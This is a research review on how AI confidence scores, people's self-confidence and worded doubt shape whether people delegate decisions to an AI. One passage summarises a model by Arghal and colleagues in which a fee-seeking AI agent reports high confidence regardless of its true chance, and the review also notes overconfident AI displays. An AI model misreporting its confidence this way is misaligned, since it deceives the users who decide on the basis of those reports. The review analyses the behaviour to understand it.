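Economists study how far one party can change another's choice just by controlling what the other learns. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She convicts no one if there is no investigation, and 30% of defendants if the investigation always finds the truth. If the prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that flags all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent, it flags 60 out of 100 defendants. Half of them are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

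A designer who wants more delegation can treat person A in the same way. With exact scores, she delegates 40% of cases. If the display shows only "high" or "low", with "high" covering every case except those at 55%, answers marked "high" are right 80% of the time, which is exactly A's threshold. If she delegates when the two are equal, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, she delegates 80% of cases. The display is perfectly calibrated, but by her own estimate she gains nothing from it. Because she overrates herself, though, the final decisions are right more often than with exact scores, at 77% instead of 75% if her own accuracy is constant, and 74.4% instead of 70.8% if it follows the AI's. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies this theory to human-AI decisions and notes that the best disclosure for the sender typically groups cases coarsely.

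The same designer couldn't use an honest display to make person B delegate more, because she already delegates everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can benefit when the receiver doesn't already take the sender's preferred action and small changes in her beliefs wouldn't alter her choice. B doesn't meet the first condition. A company paid for each delegated case would therefore want to show scores to A and hide them from B.

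This theory assumes that the sender cannot distort the message after learning the facts. Arghal and colleagues drop that assumption. Their AI agent sees its own chance of success, decides what confidence to report, and earns a fee whenever the user delegates. If the user delegates only after high reports, an agent that cares only about fees will always report high confidence in the last round, when its reputation no longer matters. The user may then do best to never delegate, to delegate only after high reports, or to always delegate, depending on how able and how honest she thinks the agent is.

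### Does the model fit what people did?

The threshold model correctly predicts that showing an AI's confidence increases delegation when people start from a low rate, such as the one image in five in the larger experiment. It would predict the fall that the researchers had expected only among people who started by delegating most images. The same reasoning suggests that if people already rely on most of what an AI plainly states, adding expressions of doubt will reduce their reliance.

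This success is weak evidence on its own, because a low rate has more room to rise than to fall. If scores merely confused people and made their choices more random, delegation would also rise from 20%, but it would rise at every score. In the census task, it rose only above 80% confidence, as the model predicts for people whose thresholds are mostly around 80%. Those participants were right only 65% of the time, so to have thresholds that high they must have overrated themselves, valued control, or both. The model also explains why people without scores chose the AI about equally often at every level of confidence, because they knew only its average accuracy.

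The model fits the data less well at low scores. Without scores, the person whose thresholds are 70, 80 and 90% delegates 20% of cases at every level of the AI's confidence. With scores, she delegates all the cases at 95%, 60% of those at 85%, 20% of those at 75%, and none at 65% or 55%. Showing scores didn't cause a similar drop among Census participants, though they may have delegated slightly less when the AI's confidence was below 60%.

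Doubting the scores would not explain this. Suppose the same person moves only halfway from the average towards each score, reading 55% as 65% and 95% as 85%. She still delegates nothing at the two lowest scores, but she delegates much less than before at the top, so her overall rate stays at 20% instead of rising.

Inattention could explain more of it. If half the participants ignored the scores, delegation at the lowest scores would fall from 20% to 10%, and delegation at a score of 95% would rise from 20% to 60%. An experiment in which 36 people saw scores could easily miss the fall and still detect the rise.

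The scores may also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* examines how people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. If a low score makes a person doubt her own answer too, *s* falls with *c*, and she may still want to hand the case over. But a high score should then make her surer of herself and more inclined to keep the case. For alignment to explain the census results, low scores would have to lower people's self-confidence more than high scores raise it.

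## How does people's confidence in themselves shape the choice?

To decide whether to delegate, people need to judge their own accuracy as well as the AI's. In experiments, they do compare the two, but they often misjudge their own accuracy.

### Delegating with only the AI's average accuracy

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues studied people who knew how accurate an AI was overall but not how sure it was about any particular case. For each of 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, participants could either choose one of ten categories or press a button to delegate the image to the AI. They never saw the AI's answers, but they earned 5 cents for each correct answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. Unlike in the two experiments on confidence scores, they could delegate an image without classifying it first, so delegating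 also saved them work.

The AI, an image classifier called GoogLeNet, was right on 77 of the 100 images. People working alone averaged 71.7%. People who could delegate averaged 74.0%, less than the 77% they would have scored by delegating every image. Their gain over people working alone could be due to chance (p = .120).

The researchers also tested the reverse, with the AI delegating to people. Another 146 people classified every image, and the researchers then paired each person with the AI. They used the person's answer instead of the AI's wherever the AI's confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

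| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

The last row counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. People who could delegate achieved about 13% of the possible improvement over working alone, while delegation by the AI achieved about 84%. The AI's rule used its own confidence on each image and people's average accuracy, and people had the same kinds of information about themselves and the AI. The AI's advantage must therefore have come from better estimates of its own accuracy, better use of those estimates, or both.

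To find out which, Fügener and colleagues asked 453 new participants to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image they rated below 4. In a third group, the computer delegated those images automatically. Advice raised the share delegated from 13.1% to 34.2%, and the automatic rule raised it to 33.5%. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule. Only the gain from the automatic rule was statistically significant (p = .048), and neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

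### Did people know what they knew?

Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows. They argue that participants were willing to use the AI, since the advice more than doubled delegation, and that participants sensibly delegated the images they felt unsure about. But how sure they felt was a poor guide to an image's difficulty. On the 59 images that at least 70% of people could classify alone, participants felt surer about the easier ones and delegated them less. On the 41 harder images, neither average certainty nor the delegation rate was clearly related to how many people could classify the image.

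But people did have some idea of when they were right. When participants who delegated freely kept an image, they got it right 43% of the time if they had rated their certainty 1, 52% for a 2, 68% for a 3 and 87% for a 4. This is compatible with the result for the harder images, because that result compares averages for each image, which hide differences between people. For example, most people might mistake a dog for a similar breed and feel sure of the wrong answer, while the few who know the breed are rightly sure of theirs.

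These figures also suggest that poor metaknowledge wasn't the only problem. Participants kept some images they felt very unsure about, even though they knew the AI was right 77% of the time. Perhaps they hadn't thought of the rule, or perhaps they valued answering for themselves. When low certainty triggered automatic delegation, people tended to report higher certainty, however difficult the image was. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have done this to keep the computer from delegating the image.

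As in the census task, the cases that people found hard may also have been hard for the AI, which would limit how much the rule could help. A rough calculation supports this. If people in the automatic group were right on 87% of the images they kept, like participants in the first group who felt certain, those images would account for about 58 of the group's 77.5 correct answers per 100 images. The AI would then have been right on about 59% of the images it received, well below its usual 77%. If people were right on only 83% of the images they kept, the figure for the AI would be about 67%. In either case, people could tell from their own uncertainty that they needed help, but not whether the AI could provide it, which a confidence score could help them judge.

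Feedback alone made little difference. In a later experiment with 289 people, some participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after each image. They delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% for those without feedback, and were about as accurate. In both groups, half the participants delegated at most one image in 100. Yet they averaged only about 54% accuracy, and most would have done much better by delegating every image. Fügener and colleagues link the low accuracy to a general fall in the quality of online participants' work during the pandemic.

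### Belief in the AI against belief in oneself

Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants each complete ten trials of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After every trial, participants estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next one and rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task.

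The paper describes delegation as accepting the AI's output, but according to its procedure, participants saw the AI's answer only after choosing whether to let it answer. The answer was therefore hidden when they made the choice, and they received feedback on the outcome afterward.

In a logistic regression of delegation across the 7,200 trials, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy (standard error 0.32) and −1.54 for self-confidence (standard error 0.34). Believing the AI to be 10 percentage points more accurate was associated with 21% higher odds of delegating, and being 10 points more confident in oneself with 14% lower odds. For someone who would otherwise delegate half the time, these differences correspond to delegating about 55% and 46% of the time, respectively.

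The paper's regression table shows that self-confidence predicted delegation even when beliefs about the AI were held constant, which contradicts the paper's introduction. The coefficient for self-confidence was weaker, at −1.12, when the model left out belief in the AI. This is probably because people who feel sure of themselves on a task often expect the AI to do well too, so the two influences partly hide each other's effects.

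The two coefficients are similar in size, as expected if people compare the AI's accuracy with their own. If their estimates of both rise by 10 points, the odds of delegating barely change. But people responded far more gradually than the all-or-nothing threshold rule implies. A 10-point change in just one estimate moved the delegation rate by only about five points.

This may be partly because participants gave their ratings before they saw the next case. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how well suited they and the AI were to each case, just before they chose. Those ratings predicted the choice much more strongly. A 10-point higher rating of oneself was associated with 62% lower odds of delegating, and a 10-point higher rating of the AI with more than double the odds. However, people who have just rated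 both sides may feel bound to choose whichever they rated higher, so asking for the ratings could have strengthened the link.

Neither experiment randomly assigned people's self-confidence, so low confidence may not cause people to delegate. Tiredness, for example, could make someone both report low confidence and delegate often.

### Learning how good the AI is

Biswas and colleagues also compared participants' judgments of the AI with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. After seeing the AI succeed or fail, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required. This slow learning could help explain why feedback alone has done so little to improve delegation.

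People's estimates of the AI also depended slightly on how it had done on the previous task. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Some of this probably reflects stable differences between optimists and sceptics, because the link nearly vanished when Biswas and colleagues looked only at changes within the same person. But the order of the tasks was random, and coming from a task where the AI was right 90% of the time rather than 30% raised people's starting estimates by about 5 points.

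### Facts about the AI and facts about the task

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether better information about each side of the comparison improves delegation. Their 240 participants used age, education, occupation and working hours to judge whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000. They first decided which of twelve cases to delegate and then classified all twelve themselves, so delegating saved no work. They did not see the AI's answers or learn whether they or the AI had been right.

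One group of 60 received charts showing how accurate the AI was for people with different characteristics, such as working hours. These charts are like a rough confidence score because they help people judge where the AI does well, but people have to combine several facts about each case themselves. Another group received charts showing how income varied with the same characteristics, which could help them make their own judgments. A third group received both sets of charts, and a control group received neither.

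People who learned about the AI delegated the most, and people who learned about incomes delegated the least, a difference of 1.8 cases out of twelve (p = .011). Compared with the control group, those who learned about the AI delegated about one more case and those who learned about incomes nearly one fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a regression that also included people's ratings of themselves and the AI, information about the AI significantly increased delegation (p = .026), and there was weaker evidence that information about incomes decreased it (p = .055). Both effects are in the direction the threshold rule predicts, but the evidence that each kind of information changes delegation by itself is only moderate.

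Neither set of charts alone clearly made the final decisions more accurate. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points with the income charts and 2.5 with the AI charts, and chance could easily explain either increase. With both sets, it rose by 7.2 points (p = .003), or nearly one more correct decision out of twelve. The group with both sets delegated slightly less than the group with only the AI charts, so the improvement didn't come simply from delegating more cases to the AI. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need to understand both their own abilities and the AI's to see which is stronger on a given case. The income charts may also have helped people answer the cases they kept, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because the group with only those charts improved so little.

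This result resembles the larger experiment on confidence scores, where the score alone raised delegation without clearly making it more effective.

### From general beliefs to particular cases

*Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) examines where these case-by-case judgments come from. It has the same number of participants, average age and median completion time as the earlier paper, so it is almost certainly a new analysis of the same experiment rather than independent evidence.

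Before starting, participants rated how capable they and the AI were at the task in general, and these ratings carried over into particular cases. In the control group, people who rated themselves 10 points higher in general rated themselves 5.5 points higher on the average case. People who rated the AI 10 points higher in general rated it 4.7 points higher on the average case. Among people who had both sets of charts, the difference for the AI shrank to about 1 point, while the difference for themselves did not change significantly. Specific information seems to have replaced people's general opinion of the AI more easily than their general opinion of themselves.

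People rated the AI higher on particular cases than in general, by about 10 points in the control group, and the gap was significant in every group except the one that saw only the AI charts. Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism". The name is questionable, because they measured general beliefs by agreement with statements and case-by-case beliefs with a slider from 0 to 100%. People's ratings of themselves showed no such gap on the same two scales, which is some evidence that the difference in scales doesn't fully explain it. But the higher ratings were not clearly too high, since they averaged between 68% and 75% across the groups and the AI was right on 77% of the records set aside to test it.

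The bigger error may have been in how people rated themselves. On average, they rated their own suitability for a case at 72% to 79%, slightly higher than they rated the AI's, although people who tried the task in a preliminary test got only 57% right. Suitability isn't exactly the same as the probability of being right, but people who rate themselves above a clearly better AI will tend to keep too many cases. Participants were also less accurate, after delegation, on cases for which they rated themselves unusually highly.

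People's ratings of themselves varied more from case to case than their ratings of the AI. Because they had little information about where the AI was strong, they had to choose which cases to delegate mainly by how sure they felt. In the group that saw only the AI charts, changes in people's ratings of the AI were about three times as strongly linked to delegation as in the control group. A confidence score gives a separate number for every case, so it could shift people's attention towards the AI in the same way.

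### When the AI's confidence changes a person's own

*As Confidence Aligns* provides evidence that working with an AI that displays its confidence changes people's confidence in themselves. In the experiment, 270 people judged incomes from census records and rated their confidence in every answer. They judged 40 records alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they saw the AI's prediction and confidence for each record. The AI's confidence averaged 80.4%, and its predictions were right 80% of the time.

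For each stage, the researchers measured how far each person's average self-confidence was from 80.4%. The gap shrank by about 0.42 standard deviations when people worked with the AI (p < .001). It widened slightly after they stopped working with it, but remained about 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The gap shrank less among people who learned after each case whether they had been right.

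The experiment had no comparison group that did 120 cases without seeing the AI's confidence, so practice could account for some of the change. Feedback weakened the shift, so it is also unclear how large the shift would be in a setting like the census task of Zhang and colleagues, where everyone got feedback. Because participants rated their own confidence on each case before seeing the AI's, the experiment shows them drifting towards the AI's usual level over many cases, but can't show how they react to a single high or low score.

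If people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the AI's usual level, the effect on delegation would depend on how sure they normally are. Alongside an AI that averages 80% confidence, someone who is normally 70% sure would become surer of herself and keep more cases, while someone who is normally 90% sure would become less sure and delegate more. An AI that usually shows low confidence would make most people less sure of themselves and readier to delegate any given case, while one that usually shows high confidence would make them surer and more reluctant. These changes in self-confidence would partly offset the direct effect of the AI's scores.

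It is also possible to work out what would happen if people adjusted to each score separately. Suppose that on seeing a score *c*, a person moves her self-confidence a fraction *a* of the way from *s* towards *c*. Her new self-confidence is *s* + *a*(*c* − *s*), and she delegates when *c* exceeds this by more than *k*, the extra accuracy she requires before giving up control. Rearranging gives

*c* > *s* + *k*/(1 − *a*).

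If she places no value on control, *k* is zero and the adjustment doesn't change her choice. A high score raises her confidence in herself and a low score lowers it, but she is still more confident in the AI when the score is high and in herself when it is low. She therefore delegates high-scoring cases and keeps low-scoring ones.

If she does value control, adjusting her self-confidence towards the AI's score makes her delegate less. Suppose she is 70% sure of her answer and delegates only if the AI's score is at least 5 points above her own confidence. Without adjusting, she delegates at scores of 75% or more. If her confidence moves halfway towards each score, she delegates only at 80% or more. A score of 78%, for example, raises her confidence to 74%, leaving the AI only 4 points ahead, so she keeps a case she would have delegated. Her choice stays the same at a score of 90%, where she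 becomes 80% sure and delegates, and at 55%, where she becomes 62.5% sure and keeps the case.

If delegating saved effort, *k* would be negative and low scores could increase delegation. If avoiding the work is worth 10 points of accuracy to her, her threshold falls from 60% to 50%, so she delegates the case at 55%. But delegating saved no effort in the census task, so partial adjustment to each score can't easily explain why people kept delegating some cases when the AI's confidence was low.

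### Who gains from knowing their own ability

A shift in self-confidence can be harmful or helpful, depending on how accurate that confidence was before. Participants in *As Confidence Aligns* were right on about 64% of the cases they did alone. If someone who correctly estimated her accuracy at 64% drifted towards 80%, she would become overconfident and start deciding cases herself that the AI would handle better. Drifting towards 80% would bring someone who thought she was right 95% of the time closer to the truth.

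Two equally able people can therefore gain very different amounts from the same AI. Person A in the earlier example overrated herself and kept every case when she saw no scores. If she had known she was right only 65% of the time, she would have delegated everything and gained 10 points.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) found this pattern for AI assistance more generally in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. In their experiment, AI improved performance more for people with low ability, and among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability accurately gained more. The largest gains went to people who had low ability and knew it. The researchers estimate that if everyone judged their own ability correctly, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much as it did.

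## What else might a confidence score do besides inform?

When people can see an AI's answer, they can check whether it makes sense. In the trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team guessed nitrogen, then saw two AI suggestions: carbon, with 93% confidence, and nitrogen, with 87%. The players could check the explanation for carbon, which used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and they kept nitrogen. If they had seen only the two scores, they would have had more reason to choose the AI that was wrong.

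People who can't see an AI's answer can't tell whether it agrees with them. This isn't always a loss, because agreement can mislead. When teams worked with two AIs and one repeated the team's wrong first guess, the teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. But when the answer is hidden, the confidence score is all people learn from the AI about the case, so they may read more into it than a probability.

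The simplest account, which *Enhancing AI Use* adopts, is that people use the score to predict how well the AI will do on each case. There is slight evidence that information about an AI can also affect delegation in other ways. In the hidden-answer experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, charts of the AI's accuracy raised people's ratings of how well suited it was to a case by only about 2 points out of 100. Yet when people gave the same ratings to themselves and the AI, those who had seen only these charts had about 36% higher odds of delegating than those who had seen none. The charts may have made delegating more attractive without changing what people thought of the AI, or a quick rating on a slider may not have captured everything they thought.

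Research on advice, gambling, blame and mental effort suggests five things a confidence score might do besides inform. Very little of it combined confidence scores with hidden answers, so applying it to that situation is mostly inference.

### Confidence as a sign of competence

The confidence heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed to students and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgments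 students thought they had made.

If an AI is well calibrated, the heuristic leads to the same choices as careful reasoning, because the AI is right more often when it is more confident. The two differ when the confidence is unjustified. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people could see the AI's answers, and they adopted 69.6% of suggestions from an overconfident AI, compared with 57.0% from a well-calibrated one. But their trust in the AI's overall capability did not differ significantly. They seem to have acted on the inflated scores without thinking better of the AI, whereas Price and Stone's students did think better of the more confident adviser.

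Some writers assume the heuristic works the same way for AI. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) cites Price and Stone when it warns that people may believe a chatbot's confident mistakes, but does not test whether they do. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* leaves it to future research to compare the influence of AI and human advisers' confidence.

Even with human advisers, the heuristic doesn't always hold. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) tested people's reflective thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation gave good grounds for certainty. A confidence score of 98% might therefore put some people off delegating.

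*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes earlier studies in which confident advisers had more influence, regardless of accuracy, when people got no feedback. When feedback was readily available, confident mistakes damaged an adviser's reputation. The paper's own simulations suggest that people without feedback can judge advisers by how often they agree with them. Someone who delegates with the answer hidden and gets no feedback can't check for accuracy or agreement, so the tendency to trust confident advisers should be especially strong.

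In the larger hidden-answer experiment, however, showing the score raised delegation about twice as much when people got feedback as when they didn't. The heuristic could explain some of the rise among people who got no feedback, because they had no evidence that the scores were accurate. It doesn't explain why the rise was larger among people who could check the scores and so had less need of a shortcut.

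People may also assume an AI is confident when they see no score. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched people and artificial agents make choices, then guessed how confident each had been. In one, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated the accuracy and response times of both in the same way, but participants thought the robot was more confident. The gap was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions.

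If people in Zhang and colleagues' census task made the same assumption, those who saw no score may have pictured a fairly confident model. A score of 55% would then have made the model seem less confident than people would have assumed without it, and the heuristic would have led them to delegate less. This fits the slight drop in delegation below 60% confidence, although people would also delegate less if they simply took the score as a probability.

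### An impression of the whole system

Confidence scores might also change what people think of the AI in general. An AI that reports when it is unsure may seem better designed, or more honest about its limits, than one that presents every answer the same way. If so, even low scores could increase delegation, because they help make high scores believable.

The best evidence for this again comes from human advisers. Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. Forecasters with lower average confidence could even seem more expert if their confidence varied enough. One plausible reason is that people take variation as a sign that the forecaster can tell easy cases from hard ones.

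A better opinion of the AI should lead people to delegate more to it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who trusted automation more in general tended to delegate more, while their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect.

*AdvisorX* (2025), a small study of a chatbot that answers university students' questions, offers some evidence on AI itself. Academic advisers rated their willingness to delegate questions to the chatbot. The average rating was 3.88 for a question it said it could not answer, 4.12 for one it answered directly, and 2.88 for a complicated one about a student who might fail a course. The chatbot's admission of uncertainty made delegating feel safer, even to an adviser who was wary of AI. But the advisers could read its responses, and the ratings were for different questions, so we can't tell from them how much the admission mattered.

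If scores improve people's opinion of the whole system, showing them should increase delegation at every level of confidence. In the census task, it did not do so when the model's confidence was between 50% and 80%. But the practice cases had already given participants a rough idea of the model's general ability, so they had little left to learn about it. A score might have more influence on someone using an AI for the first time.

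In the larger experiment, the effect of the confidence score shrank a little when the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes and demographic differences. Some of the effect may therefore have come from people thinking better of the AI, but probably not most of it.

### A dislike of unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known risks over unknown ones. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) illustrates it with the Ellsberg paradox. In one version of the paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People usually prefer to draw from the half-and-half urn, whether red or black wins the prize. Their beliefs about the mix can't explain both preferences, because the other urn can't hold fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black ones.

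Without a confidence score, a person doesn't know the AI's chance of being right on a particular case. A score of 75% gives her a known chance of error, which she may find easier to accept even if she would have guessed 75%. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones, therefore predicts more delegation even when the score is close to the AI's average accuracy and so gives her almost no new information.

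The census task tests this fairly directly, because the model was right on 75% of the cases. Delegation changed little when the score was between 70% and 80%. But the practice cases may already have removed most of the ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion may have only a weak effect here, partly because a person who keeps the case is still betting on unknown odds, since she doesn't know her own chance of being right. The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky also found that ambiguity aversion mostly appears when people compare a clear bet with a vague one, and largely disappears when they consider the vague bet alone. In both experiments on confidence scores, each participant saw scores either throughout or not at all, so nobody compared an AI whose chances of being right they knew with one whose chances they didn't.

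Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, report a result that may reflect ambiguity aversion, although they weren't testing for it. Their 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. Another participant received a bonus if the answer that counted was right on one randomly chosen puzzle. Before choosing, people saw a chart of errors that indicated the delegate's ability, but no record of their own errors. More risk-averse people were more likely to delegate, even after the researchers adjusted for how many errors people thought they had made.

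Ordinary risk aversion doesn't easily explain this. The other participant either got the bonus or didn't, so the only question was which choice made the bonus more likely. A preference for the delegate's better-known odds could explain it, and so could fear of punishment, because the other participant could reduce the decision-maker's pay after a bad outcome.

### A reason to give others, and oneself

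A confidence score might also help people justify delegating. If a case goes wrong, a manager who can say the AI was 90% confident has a better defence than one who delegated it with no idea how reliable the AI was. The score may also reassure her that she was right to delegate.

*Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether delegating to a machine reduces blame. Half the participants could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm designed to make as many errors as the people in the room. Everyone also chose how much to add to or take from the pay of the person responsible for their bonus, up to €4. They chose an amount for each case, depending on whether that person had delegated and whether the result was good or bad. When the result was bad, they added an average of €1.30 if the person had delegated to the machine and €0.85 if the person had used their own answers (p = .041).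 With a human delegate, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. Delegating to a machine gained people about 44 cents after a bad result, compared with about 10 cents for delegating to a person. Judging from the reported p-values, the difference between the gains is only about 1.3 standard errors.

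Participants also did not clearly take advantage of the machine. About 56% delegated to a machine and 46% to a person, a difference that was not significant. With so few people, the result is compatible with anything from 6 points less delegation to machines to 26 points more. People's opinion of their own work was more clearly linked to delegation. Each additional error they thought they had made was associated with about 50% higher odds of delegating.

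Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people delegated more often to an AI than to another person in two much larger experiments, with 5,639 participants in all. People chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also let an AI or another participant decide, in which case they would never learn which donation went ahead. Although participants received no information about the AI's quality or how it worked, 17% delegated to it in the first experiment, compared with 6.75% who delegated to a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person.

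The second experiment also varied whether the choice was real, with researchers paying out one donation in ten for some participants and making the choice hypothetical for others. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Among participants who could delegate to an AI, those facing a real choice also rated AI's ability to make such decisions slightly higher (2.81 versus 2.63 on a five-point scale). Among those who could delegate to a person, real consequences made no difference to ratings of AI.

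Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-justification. People who want to avoid responsibility for a hard choice persuade themselves that the AI would choose well, which is easier when they know little about it. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while only 4% of those who delegated to a person gave this reason. They more often said they wanted to hand over responsibility.

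This is evidence against a simple version of ambiguity aversion, because people were willing to delegate to an AI they knew almost nothing about. It also complicates the idea that people need a number to justify delegating. If vagueness lets people believe what suits them, a low score could take away their excuse for delegating. Someone who would have told herself that the AI probably knew best can't easily do so after seeing that it is only 55% confident.

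The experiments did not compare a vague description of the AI with a precise one. Hüholt and Szech expect that more information about the AI could legitimise delegation and increase it further. The change in ratings was small, and the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The donation choice also has no agreed right answer, so the AI's chance of being right isn't well defined.

Neither of these studies showed people a confidence score, so the idea that a score helps people justify delegating is an inference. Avoiding blame from others is unlikely to explain the census result, because participants didn't have to defend their choices to anyone and only a few cents of their own money depended on each answer. Having a good reason to delegate could matter far more to a doctor or a loan officer.

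### Permission to skip the work

A high confidence score may encourage cognitive offloading, which means shifting mental work onto something outside one's head, such as a calculator or a written list. A person who sees the score may decide she doesn't need to work on the case at all. She could save effort by delegating without a score too, but the score can make skipping the work seem safe.

It matters whether she sees the score before or after working on the case. Suppose she would be right 60% of the time after a glance and 75% after a minute's thought, and the AI's score is 70%. If she sees the score first, she may compare it with her first impression and hand over a case that she should keep after a minute's thought. Delegating early would then lower accuracy by 5 percentage points, which may be acceptable to save a minute on a minor case but not on an important one.

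The census task and the main part of the larger experiment can't show whether confidence scores encourage people to skip work, because participants had already answered each case when they chose whether to delegate it. Zhang and colleagues also made participants wait ten seconds before submitting a prediction, to encourage them to pay attention. If scores do encourage people to skip work, they could increase delegation more in workplaces where people can delegate a case without reading it.

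People delegate difficult decisions more often. In the first donation experiment, delegation rose from 9.8% among people who found the choice very easy to 23.7% among those who found it very difficult. In the second, it rose from 16.8% to 41.0%. Hüholt and Szech mention saved effort as one possible reason, but point out that it can't fully explain the preference for AI, since delegating to a person saves just as much effort.

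People can also delegate more difficult cases even when delegating saves them no work. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, participants had to classify every case anyway, but they still delegated more of the cases they found difficult, even when they rated themselves and the AI the same. Information about an AI can also add to the work. People who received charts about both incomes and the AI reported a higher mental load than those who received neither, though they also made the best decisions.

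People don't always delegate, even when it saves work. In the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, delegation rates were low, but naming an everyday object takes a few seconds, so participants had little effort to save. They also saw no confidence scores, so the experiments can't show whether a high score would have made skipping the work more tempting.

### Telling the explanations apart

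These explanations can all be true at once, and nearly all of them predict more delegation when the AI is very confident. They make different predictions about lower scores and about what would strengthen the effect.

| Explanation | Where showing scores should raise delegation | What should strengthen the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the case | At scores above the person's threshold, with a fall below it | Evidence that the scores are accurate |
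| Confidence heuristic | At high scores, even if they are inflated | Having no feedback or other check |
| Impression of the whole system | At all scores, and on cases with no score | Scores that vary widely |
| Ambiguity aversion | Even at scores close to the AI's average accuracy | Not knowing that average beforehand |
| Justification | At high scores, with a possible fall at low ones | Having to defend the choice |
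| Saved effort | At high scores, on cases the person has not yet worked on | Longer or harder cases |

Requiring people to explain their choices to somebody else would help to test whether confidence scores increase delegation by providing a justification or by removing ambiguity. If scores work as a justification, this requirement should increase their effect. But *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* describes accountability as a proven way to reduce ambiguity aversion, so the effect should shrink if scores work by removing ambiguity.

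An experimenter could also show scores on only half the cases, chosen at random. If people then delegated more of the unscored cases too, compared with people who saw no scores at all, the scores must have improved their opinion of the AI in general, because information about individual cases would not have this effect. The experimenter could test for saved effort by letting some people delegate before working on a case and others only afterwards.

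The census results count against a large rise in delegation at every score. At low scores, a better impression of the AI could raise delegation by as much as the information lowers it, which would hide the rise. In the earlier example of a person whose thresholds are 70, 80 and 90%, information alone reduces delegation from 20% to zero at scores of 55% and 65%, and leaves it at 20% at a score of 75%. If a better impression added 20 percentage points at every score, delegation would seem unchanged at the two lower scores but would double to 40% at 75%. Zhang and colleagues saw no such jump, though their experiment was small enough to miss a rise of a few points.

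## Does confidence stated in words have the same effect?

Chatbots usually express confidence in phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's", which linguists call epistemic markers. In experiments where people see the phrase but not the answer, doubtful phrases sharply reduce delegation, but confident ones barely raise it. People already rely on most of what a chatbot states without such a phrase, so a confident one can increase their reliance only slightly.

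### Relying on the first few words

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, ran the basic experiment with 25 people. Participants saw a question, such as what the capital of Palau is, and only the opening of a reply from an AI named Marvin. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin's hidden answer or look the answer up themselves later. In the census task, by contrast, participants who didn't delegate could fall back on an answer they had already given.

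Each participant made this choice for 106 questions. The researchers used the capitals that players of an online quiz site found hardest, so that most participants would have to rely on the wording. They took the wording from replies that nine language models, including GPT-4, gave to multiple-choice questions in 2023.

| Opening of the reply | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
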